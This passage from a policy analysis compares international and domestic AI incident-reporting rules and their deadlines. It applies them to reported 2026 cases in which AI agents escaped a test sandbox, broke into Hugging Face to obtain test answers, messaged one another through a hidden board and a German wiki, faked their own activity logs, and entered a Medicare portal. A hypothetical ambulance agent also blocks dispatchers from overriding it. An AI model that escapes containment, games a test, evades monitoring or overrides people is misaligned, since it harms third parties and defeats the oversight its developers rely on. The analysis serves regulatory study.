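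*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the U.S.-China dialogue was due to meet again by November. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes found on 17 November that public materials did not explain which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

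Accounts of the Shenzhen talks on 18 and 19 November focus on military decisions. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story about his remarks, does not mention the incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a definition of an incident, a severity threshold or a deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

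For now, the channel is therefore an agreement to communicate, without any public duty to report a particular event.

### The EU's interest and Article 78(5)

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that Brussels is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, Uuk reports. She argued that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur. Several European organisations have also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk's account of these proposals does not define a notifiable incident.

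The EU already has a legal route for sharing reports with other countries. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep companies' information confidential, including trade secrets. Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the regulators of countries outside the EU on three conditions:

- the exchange is necessary
- it complies with international and trade agreements
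- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection

The route could cover reports from providers of general-purpose models, because Article 55 places the information they submit under the same confidentiality rules. Arnold and Llerena argue that the AI Office will soon hold information useful for public safety and cybersecurity in the United States, and that not setting up an exchange would be a missed opportunity. For example, Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. With an arrangement in place, the Commission could share its findings with an American regulator.

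Article 78(5) allows the Commission to share incident reports but does not require it to, and sets no deadline or test for which incidents are important enough to share. It also allows sharing only with "regulatory authorities". The UK's AI Security Institute, which Arnold and Llerena recommend as a source of expertise, might not qualify because it does research on models and does not regulate companies. The United States has no general federal AI regulator, although an agency with powers over part of the industry might be eligible.

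If Cal OES and the AI Office both reported the same incident to an American agency, the agency would need a common reference number, or enough detail to match the reports, to avoid counting the incident twice.

### Would governments reveal their own incidents?

Many people doubt that governments would report AI incidents to each other honestly. A notice about an escaped agent could reveal what a secret model can do or which safeguards failed, and it could damage a company that the reporting government wants to protect. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese official might expect Washington to cite any admitted accident as grounds for new restrictions.

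The United States and China also have a poor record with hotlines. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, Lim and Kok write. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer calls about the "spy balloon". Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline meant to prevent escalation within minutes would not work with such delays.

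Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies that a notification system requires only that both countries recognize they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. The nuclear convention partly supports him. Cold War rivals accepted it because it required them to report the consequences of an accident, not the design of a weapon. Countries could similarly report which outside systems an AI agent had entered and how to block it, without describing how the developer trained the model.

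The convention has not ended concealment. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident at its nuclear plant there, and no country accepted responsibility. Because the levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, a government could also have argued that the release had no safety significance for other states and so did not require a notice.

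The health regulations more directly address cases where a government does not report. The WHO can act on information from other sources and ask the country to verify it, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. There was still a delay at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day, but China replied only on 3 January.

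Reporting an incident can also harm the country that reports it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Similarly, if a government reported a dangerous fault in one of its companies' models, other countries could ban the product. A treaty might limit such reactions, but the International Health Regulations already tried to limit unnecessary travel restrictions and did not prevent these.

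The nuclear and health cases suggest that notification works best when others are likely to discover the event anyway. Radiation sets off foreign monitors, and sick travellers arrive at foreign hospitals. Others can also discover some AI incidents. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. But no foreign instrument will detect thieves copying a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer inside a laboratory.

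A duty to answer questions may therefore be more realistic at first than a duty to volunteer every incident. If a government found an unknown agent in its power grid, it could ask whether the agent came from the other country and expect an acknowledgement within a fixed time. The other government might not know the answer unless a domestic rule required its companies to report incidents to it quickly.

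## Reporting deadlines and when they start to run

Domestic rules give companies between one hour and 15 days to report an incident to the authorities. When a report is due also depends on the event that starts this period, which differs from rule to rule.

| Rule | Time limit for the first report | Starting event |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2 days for an irreversible infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident |
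| EU, Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for an irreversible infrastructure disruption; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California, SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
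| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | In New York, by the governor's account, the company determines that an incident occurred |
| China, operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Awareness, in most readings |
| China, central government bodies | 2 hours | Awareness, in most readings |
| China, other network operators | 4 hours | Awareness, in most readings |
| China, network data security regulation | 24 hours | The company discovers a flaw that threatens national security or the public interest |

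The EU's reporting periods are maximums. Under Article 73, as reproduced by the European Commission, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The Code's periods are commitments by the companies that signed it, while Article 55 of the Act requires only a report "without undue delay".

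A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of people's rights that reaches several member states, such as the same unlawful practice by one company in three of them at once. A firm that sold the discriminatory hiring tool in three countries might therefore have two days to report it, while the maker of a system that killed someone would have ten. The shorter deadline is easier to defend as a way to let several national authorities coordinate, because the order makes little sense as a ranking of severity.

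California's 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES. The developer must still send Cal OES a report within 15 days.

### Who has 30 minutes in China

According to several accounts, China's measures give companies 30 minutes to report the most serious incidents. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* describes a window that "shrinks to just 30 minutes". JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026) describes a 30-minute limit for operators of critical infrastructure when an incident falls in the top two levels.

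Both accounts are wrong. According to the CAC's official Chinese-language Q&A, an operator of critical infrastructure must report within one hour to the police and to its "protection department", the regulator responsible for that sector. If the incident is major or particularly major, the department must then inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes of receiving the report. The 30-minute limit therefore applies to the department, not the operator. Latham & Watkins reads the measures the same way.

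A railway company has one hour to report an incident of any severity, and the national authorities may not hear of it until 90 minutes after the company's reporting period began. An ordinary company has four hours, and the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then has one hour to pass on a major incident, so the report can take up to five hours to reach the national authorities.

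CADE also applies the one-hour limit to all network operators, although the final measures give most operators four hours. The broader limit may come from the December 2023 draft, which SCMP's *Under China's new security rules, internet operators must report hacks and cybercrimes* covered.

### Why the starting events can lie weeks apart

The first person to notice harm from an AI system is usually a customer or patient, who may not know that AI was involved. A hospital investigating an injury may suspect a nurse first, then its own network, and only then the software. If the software company built its product on another firm's model, it has to check its logs before it can tell that firm anything. Each of these steps can take days, and each corresponds to a different event that could start a reporting deadline.

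Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly, so a provider that knows of an injury but has no reason to connect it with its system is arguably not yet aware of a serious incident. If awareness of the harm were enough, the reporting period would start earlier. Under the timelines that Samwald and colleagues set out, the Code avoids this dispute by starting the period when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a provider that reasonably suspects the model caused the harm can't wait for proof.

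When "discovery" occurs under SB 53 depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learns on 1 May that someone has stolen a model's weights, and on 10 June that the thief used them to injure someone. The 15 days can't start before 10 June, because the theft was not a critical safety incident until the injury. The report is due on 25 June, nearly eight weeks after the developer learned of the theft.

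New York's reporting period may start even later. Governor Hochul's office announced a limit of 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also started the period when a developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A company can hold that belief for weeks before it determines that there was an incident. If only a determination starts the period, New York's 72-hour deadline can fall after California's 15-day deadline.

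Latham & Watkins find no explicit starting event in China's measures and infer that the period starts with awareness. China Law Library translates the relevant article as requiring operators to assess an incident "upon becoming aware" of it, and Zhong Lun count the four hours from detection. However, a note on the reporting form that JETRO reproduces gives the deadline as four hours after the incident occurs. Awareness is the better reading, because a company that found a leak a day after it happened could not meet a deadline that ran from occurrence.

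The need to grade incidents can also make it unclear when the deadline starts to run. Suppose a company discovers on Monday that strangers have downloaded 800,000 people's records, then learns on Thursday that the true figure is 1.2 million, and only the second figure meets the reporting threshold. The company would say that its four hours began on Thursday, but an official could answer that it knew of the incident on Monday and graded it wrongly. A cautious company would report on Monday, but if the figure stayed at 800,000, the CAC would have a report of an incident that was never reportable.

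Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 starts the reporting period from the date a company should have known about an incident, so a company that reads its complaints once a month gets later deadlines than one that reads them daily. China's measures partly address this by requiring operators to include a duty to report incidents promptly in their contracts with security and maintenance firms.

### One event on a calendar

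Suppose a developer sells ambulance services a dispatch system built on its own frontier model. On day 0, the system's AI agent ignores its instructions and marks emergency calls from a district of 150,000 people as resolved, and a patient dies waiting for an ambulance. On day 3, after the patient's family complains, the ambulance service finds the unanswered calls and blames the telephone network. On day 12, it sends its logs to the developer, which sees that its model closed the calls. On day 20, the developer confirms that the agent acted on its own and blocked the dispatchers' attempts to reopen them.

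The due dates below apply if all the rules are in force and cover the system, the death counts as a death from loss of control under the American state laws, and the failure qualifies under China's rules as a disruption of medical care for more than 100,000 people. The dates count calendar days and ignore any extension for weekends.

| Rule | Day the period starts | Latest due date |
|---|---|---|
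| China, reported by the ambulance service | Day 3 | Day 3, within four hours (one hour if the system is critical infrastructure) |
| California, if the agent still endangers other patients | Day 12 | Day 13 |
| New York, if a reasonable belief is enough | Day 12 | Day 15 |
| Article 73, death | Day 12 | Day 22 |
| Code of Practice, death | Day 12 | Day 22 |
| New York, if the company must first determine that an incident occurred | Day 20 | Day 23 |
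| California, if the developer discovers the incident when it reads the logs | Day 12 | Day 27 |
| California, if it discovers the loss of control only on confirming the cause | Day 20 | Day 35 |

Illinois has the same 72 hours, so its due date would match New York's if the starting event were the same.

Under Article 73, the developer must report immediately when it suspects a link on day 12, and day 22 is only the outer limit. The deadline also depends on how the phrase "where applicable, the deployer" is read. The more plausible reading is that it refers to deployers that have to report in the provider's place, but a provider can't be sure that a court would agree. If the ambulance service's awareness on day 3 started the developer's ten days, the report would be due on day 13, one day after the developer first heard of the problem. With a two-day limit, it would be due on day 5, a week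 before the developer heard of it. This uncertainty is a good reason to report on day 12.

The EU dates depend on the type of harm. If the patient had been seriously injured but survived, the report would be due by day 27 under both Article 73 and the Code. For an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, both would require a report by day 14. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code would require one by day 17.

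The first reports fall anywhere from day 3 to day 35. If day 0 were 10 December, the Chinese report would arrive on 13 December and the last Californian one could arrive on 14 January. If both authorities sorted reports by date of receipt, they would then count the same death in different years. This would hardly affect totals over a decade, but it could distort a comparison of single years if each country had only a few incidents.

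### Where the time limits come from

The EU's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days almost certainly come from its medical device rules. Article 87 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Its language about causal links and incomplete first reports is also nearly the same as the AI Act's. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had a single limit of 15 days, and the European Parliament wanted 72 hours. The final text adopted the graded limits.

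The AI Act copied the medical device deadlines but changed which incidents they cover. It replaced threats to public health with infrastructure disruptions and widespread infringements, and left unanticipated deterioration in health out of the ten-day group. An unexpected, serious injury must therefore be reported within ten days if a pacemaker caused it, but within 15 days if a high-risk AI system outside the medical rules did.

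The case for a 15-day deadline is weaker for AI than for medical implants. Two weeks is a reasonable time for a manufacturer to get an implant back from a hospital and examine it. A software provider can often read its logs the same day, and hundreds of customers may be running the same faulty version. However, finding out why a model produced a particular output can be slow.

China's hour-based deadlines come from emergency response. The Cybersecurity Law puts the duty to report alongside the duty to start an emergency plan. The industry ministry's *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法* (2009), an earlier reporting rule for telecom companies, was likewise based on an internet security emergency plan. Similar limits apply outside computing. China's 2006 national emergency plan sorts disasters into the same four levels and gives local governments at most four hours to report the top two. A 2007 regulation on workplace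 accidents gives the head of a company one hour to report, then each level of government two hours to inform the next. The cybersecurity measures have the same structure, with a short limit for the company and another for each office that passes the report on.

The CAC says it wants prompt reports because they help the authorities respond in time and keep the harm from spreading. A device regulator mainly wants to know whether the product is defective, which takes longer to find out.

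### Early reports and fuller ones

A report within hours lets an authority warn other users and helps preserve evidence. Samwald and colleagues note that by the time a company learns of an incident, information about it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". An early deadline also limits a company's chance to investigate privately and conclude that it has nothing to report.

The people who would report an incident are often also trying to stop the damage, and what they write in the first hours may be wrong. Errors matter more in the EU because Article 73 gives the market surveillance authority seven days from receiving a notification to take appropriate measures. An incomplete report on day 2 could therefore oblige officials to act by day 9, before the provider knows the cause.

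Most of the rules split the report into stages to allow for both speed and accuracy. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, but sets no separate deadline for the second. Under the Code, a provider updates its initial report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures, including measures against the risks related to it. If the ambulance developer resolved its incident on day 40, its final report would be due on day 100. An incident that took a year to resolve could produce an initial report, about a dozen updates and a final report.

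In China, an operator that can't yet judge the cause or likely course of an incident may first report only the basic facts, the effects so far and the measures taken. Accounts differ on when the rest is due. China Law Library gives 24 hours, the limit in the 2023 draft, and JETRO gives 72 hours, which also appears in the note on the form. Latham & Watkins and Zhong Lun say only that the rest must follow promptly. The operator must also file a summary report of causes, harm and responsibility within 30 days after it finishes dealing with the incident.

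Switzerland has a similar arrangement for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Operators have 24 hours from discovering an attack to file the first report and 14 days to complete it, according to the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's page *Reporting obligation*.

California relies on one report, which the developer may amend but doesn't have to. This could make the record understate harm, because a developer has much more reason to correct a report after finding that the incident was harmless than after finding a second victim.

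The earlier a report is due, the more reports will turn out not to describe serious incidents. Suppose 100 events in a year look as if they might be serious incidents, and full investigations would confirm 40. If companies must report on suspicion, the authority receives 100 reports, and 60 of them should later be withdrawn or moved to a lower category. If companies may investigate first, it receives about 40, or perhaps 35 if they wrongly clear themselves in five cases. If both countries counted first reports, the one requiring reports on suspicion would show 2.5 to 3 times as many incidents as the one allowing investigation first, even though the same events happened in both.

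Penalties for lateness increase the number of initial reports. According to JETRO, China's amended Cybersecurity Law, passed in October 2025, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for a company that neglects its security duties with serious consequences, and up to 1 million for the staff responsible. A company that has four hours to decide and is unsure whether an incident qualifies will probably report it.

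Reclassification can also shorten the deadline. A patient whose injury had a 15-day limit may die in the second week, which changes the limit to ten days. Article 73 has no procedure for changing the category or withdrawing a report, so national authorities could handle such cases differently.

A longer deadline can also reduce the number of reports. Under the Code, if several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, a provider may cover them all in its report on the first. Suppose a model causes similar injuries, one a day for 30 days, and the provider learns of each immediately. Two reports could cover them all with a 15-day limit, but the provider would need ten if the limit were two days.

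American nuclear regulation allows for early reports that turn out to be mistaken. Plant operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of certain events within one, four or eight hours, and often have 60 days to submit a full written report. If an operator later finds that an event was not reportable, it can retract the notification. The commission keeps the entry on its website with a notice of the retraction, so anyone counting events can include or exclude the retracted ones.

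## The same events under each set of rules

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had entered or used external computer systems without permission. Officials, lawyers and journalists have disagreed about which of these incidents the companies had to report. No court appears to have ruled on any of them.

### The Hugging Face breach

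On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with the usual safety filters switched off. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

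On 5 August, two OpenAI employees gave more details at a security conference. Küsters recounts in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that separate test runs had found a way to exchange messages and begun to work together. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and the company noticed only about two months later, because of an unrelated outage. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found the shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded to what it knew.

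The breach is listed in the OECD's public incident monitor under the title *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The entry classes it as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to an attack on another company's infrastructure. The entry is machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official view, but it reasonably applies the OECD's definition, which is broader than those in the reporting laws.

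### California's four categories

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. If it had met the threshold, OpenAI's report would have been due by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after its public announcement. The four categories apply as follows:

- *Access to model weights.* This category requires a death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so it would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.
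- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* On the usual reading, this requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing that either company has described comes close.
- *Loss of control.* Many people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but this category also requires a death or bodily injury.
- *Deception of the developer.* This category can apply without any harm, so it is the only one in real doubt.

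When Arnold and Llerena analysed the deception category in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local's account of the later findings includes secret messages between agents and faked entries in their own activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception, but METR and Redwood published it more than two weeks after Snow had given the state's view. Küsters offers some evidence against deception. The agents apparently acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, so OpenAI's main problem was finding those passages among millions of others, not concealment. That doesn't rule out deception, because an agent can write openly about its plan in one place and falsify a log in another.

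SB 53 excludes tests only in its deception category, and only if they are designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But Arnold and Llerena consider the breach too remote from a disaster on the scale the definition requires. The word "increased" makes the condition even harder to apply, because how much of an increase an official sees may depend on whether they already expected models to behave this way.

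Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, though less certain than Snow's remark suggests. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, Snow did not explain which condition was not met. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

The loss-of-control category would probably have applied if the attack had disabled software in a clinic and one patient had suffered a minor injury as a result. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same question in all three states.

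Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. He wrote that bill, so he has an interest in making that claim. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach, although Cal OES says OpenAI did not have to report it.

### The dispute over EU law

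OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This does not prove that the AI Act required a report, because a company that doubts it has a duty to report may still file a short report to avoid a dispute. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

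Legal experts disagree about whether the duty applied. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents may not be. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, thinks it probably fell outside the Act. He argues that Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55's reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so he finds no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office.

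Zhang Ying (2026), in the Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On a strict reading, then, the unreleased model was not a general-purpose model, and Article 55 could not apply to it.

The European Commission told the legal news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. If internal use does count, OpenAI could have duties for a model that no customer has used. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the testing exemption turned out to be that broad.

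The exemption does not cover real-world testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a sensible policy, but a developer's lawyers could argue that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into real-world testing.

Küsters' objection may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it, and the objection would apply to only part of the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal model it never released was "chiefly" responsible, which suggests that Sol was partly responsible.

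Even if the Act covers the models, the breach must be serious enough to require a report. It killed nobody, and neither company has described an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether it qualifies as harm to property would depend on how badly the agents damaged Hugging Face's systems. The Code of Practice is easier to apply because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches and covers the whole life of a model, including development. OpenAI signed the whole Code, so it had probably committed to reporting the breach within five days of learning that its models were involved, whether or not the Act required this.

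The AI Office has not published an answer on whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised doubts about this coverage. Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the Commission fined either company for failing to report and the company appealed, the EU's courts could settle what the testing exemption covers.

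No Chinese authority appears to have said how China's rules would treat the breach. The two companies probably didn't have to report it there, since the affected systems were not on a network in China. If the same attack had hit a model-sharing platform in Shanghai, the platform would have had to report it if the incident reached a threshold. A direct loss of 5 million yuan, about $700,000, would be enough, and investigating and repairing a large break-in might cost that much. Without such a loss, officials would have to rely on the final clause about serious threats to security or public order.

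### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German-language site for programmers, and used it to message one another. They left about 18,000 messages according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), or roughly 17,000 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), which adds that people had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. Outside researchers published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

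Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the EU. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report about the wiki but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Both accounts seem to draw on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Regnier says only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, and some journalists may have taken him to mean the wiki. A researcher counting the EU's reports about OpenAI therefore can't be sure whether there were one or two.

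It is also unclear on what grounds the Act would require a report. The Next Web points out that nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits poorly, because anyone may edit the wiki and so writing on it was not obviously a break-in. The best argument for requiring a report may be that the flood of messages made the site unusable for programmers, which would count as harm to property under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems. But hardly any programmers were using it. The Code sets deadlines by type of harm, so an event without a listed harm has no deadline.

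SB 53 does not cover the episode, according to Mission Local. Again, only the deception category could arguably apply. Agents that move their conversation to an outside website may be avoiding their developer's monitoring, but it is hard to show that 18,000 messages on an old wiki made a catastrophe materially more likely.

China's annex has a criterion for altered websites, but it counts views of harmful content an attacker has posted. Messages between agents about their tasks would probably not qualify, however many people read them.

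Euractiv describes another incident from May, in which OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported what seems to have been its worst incident but not a milder one. OpenAI's choices fit the text of the Act fairly well, because an attempt that harms nobody is at most a near miss.

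### The visa forms and the Medicare portal

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. None of the three sets of rules would clearly require a report. The applications caused none of the harms in the EU's definition, and filling in a public form is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach. California would require a report only if the model had deceived Anthropic, but by Anthropic's account, it used the wrong website to finish its task. Even if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, 20 unprocessed forms would not have reached any of China's numerical thresholds.

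The same mistake could have had a different result if the model had submitted more forms. If it had submitted two million applications and taken the visa service down for two days, people would have missed flights and family visits, and the website's operator in China would very likely have had to report an outage.

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June was more serious because OpenAI's model entered non-public parts of the service. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

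This reaction shows that a government can want to know about incidents that fall below a harm threshold. The breach caused no bodily injury, so it falls outside three of SB 53's four categories. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it would meet the conditions of the fourth, which covers deception. In the EU, it raises the same questions about testing as the Hugging Face breach. The Code's cybersecurity category might apply, but it is unclear whether a breach with no known access to patients' records is serious enough.

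If the portal belonged to a Chinese health agency, it is unclear whether China's rules would require a report. The breach exposed no known personal records and caused no reported outage, so it would not reach the thresholds for either. Officials might still apply the final clause if they decided that an AI agent inside a government health system posed a relatively serious threat to the public interest. The health agency would be responsible for reporting and could do so only if it noticed the intrusion.

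### Nineteen published cases and one or two official reports

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Far less is known about official reports. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office and may have reported the wiki incident, but it had sent no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

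So the public knows of 19 cases from the company and one or two reports to a regulator. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI Office can receive reports without announcing them. But Uuk notes that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred. It would have had less reason to ask if official reports had already covered every incident.

Different definitions explain much of the gap. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting "misalignment", which Euractiv describes as models taking unexpected actions. A case can fit that description without causing harm, but the EU's definition requires one of four kinds of harm. OpenAI could therefore publish 19 cases and report two of them without breaking any rule.

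The company's own list isn't a neutral measure either. Fischer and Presta observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. In July, KQED could find only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. A ranking by published cases would have placed these two last because they had been the most open. KQED cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no failures, and Meta disclosed an incident later that summer.

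### A death, a theft and a biased credit score

In all four main 2026 incidents, agents did something their developers had not asked for, and no injuries are known. Three invented cases test other parts of the rules.

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read chest scans. The software labels a tumour as a harmless scar, the doctor relies on that result, and the patient dies a year later of a cancer that earlier treatment would probably have cured. In EU terms, the software has indirectly led to the patient's death. But diagnostic software is normally a medical device, so the manufacturer has ten days to report the death to the medical device authorities. The death does not appear among the AI Act reports.

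California would not require a report either. The software may not be a frontier model, a wrong answer is not a loss of control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. American device makers must report such deaths to the Food and Drug Administration as device failures, usually within 30 days. China's cybersecurity measures have no criterion based on deaths. Several governments could therefore learn about this patient without adding her to a count of AI incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) says Article 73 should help authorities identify harmful patterns in high-risk AI systems early, but for misread scans they will have to look in the device reports.

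The answer changes if the patient shows her scan to a general chatbot that tells her not to worry. If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Code gives the model's provider ten days to report her death after learning that its model was involved. Her death would then count as an AI incident because she used a product that nobody had approved for diagnosis.

In the second case, a thief copies the weights of a frontier model that is already on sale, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy. A developer that signed the EU's Code must report the theft within five days if it is a serious breach, and losing an entire frontier model would be hard to call minor. California requires no report until the theft leads to an injury or death. China's requirements depend on how officials classify and value the weights.

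The last case concerns a credit-scoring system that a firm sells to banks in Austria, Hungary and Slovakia. It gives low scores to people whose surnames are common in a minority group, and 40,000 of them lose the chance of a loan. Of the three cases, only this one clearly falls under Article 73. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists the Commission's examples of reportable breaches, which include credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. The 40,000 applicants should satisfy the draft's "large scale" test. The breach is also likely to be a widespread infringement, so the firm would have two days to report it.

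The firm would report to the authority in each country where the incident occurred. Each of the three countries could then add one to its total, so a single faulty system could be counted three times. California and China would add nothing, for the same reasons as with the discriminatory hiring tool.

### Nine events compared

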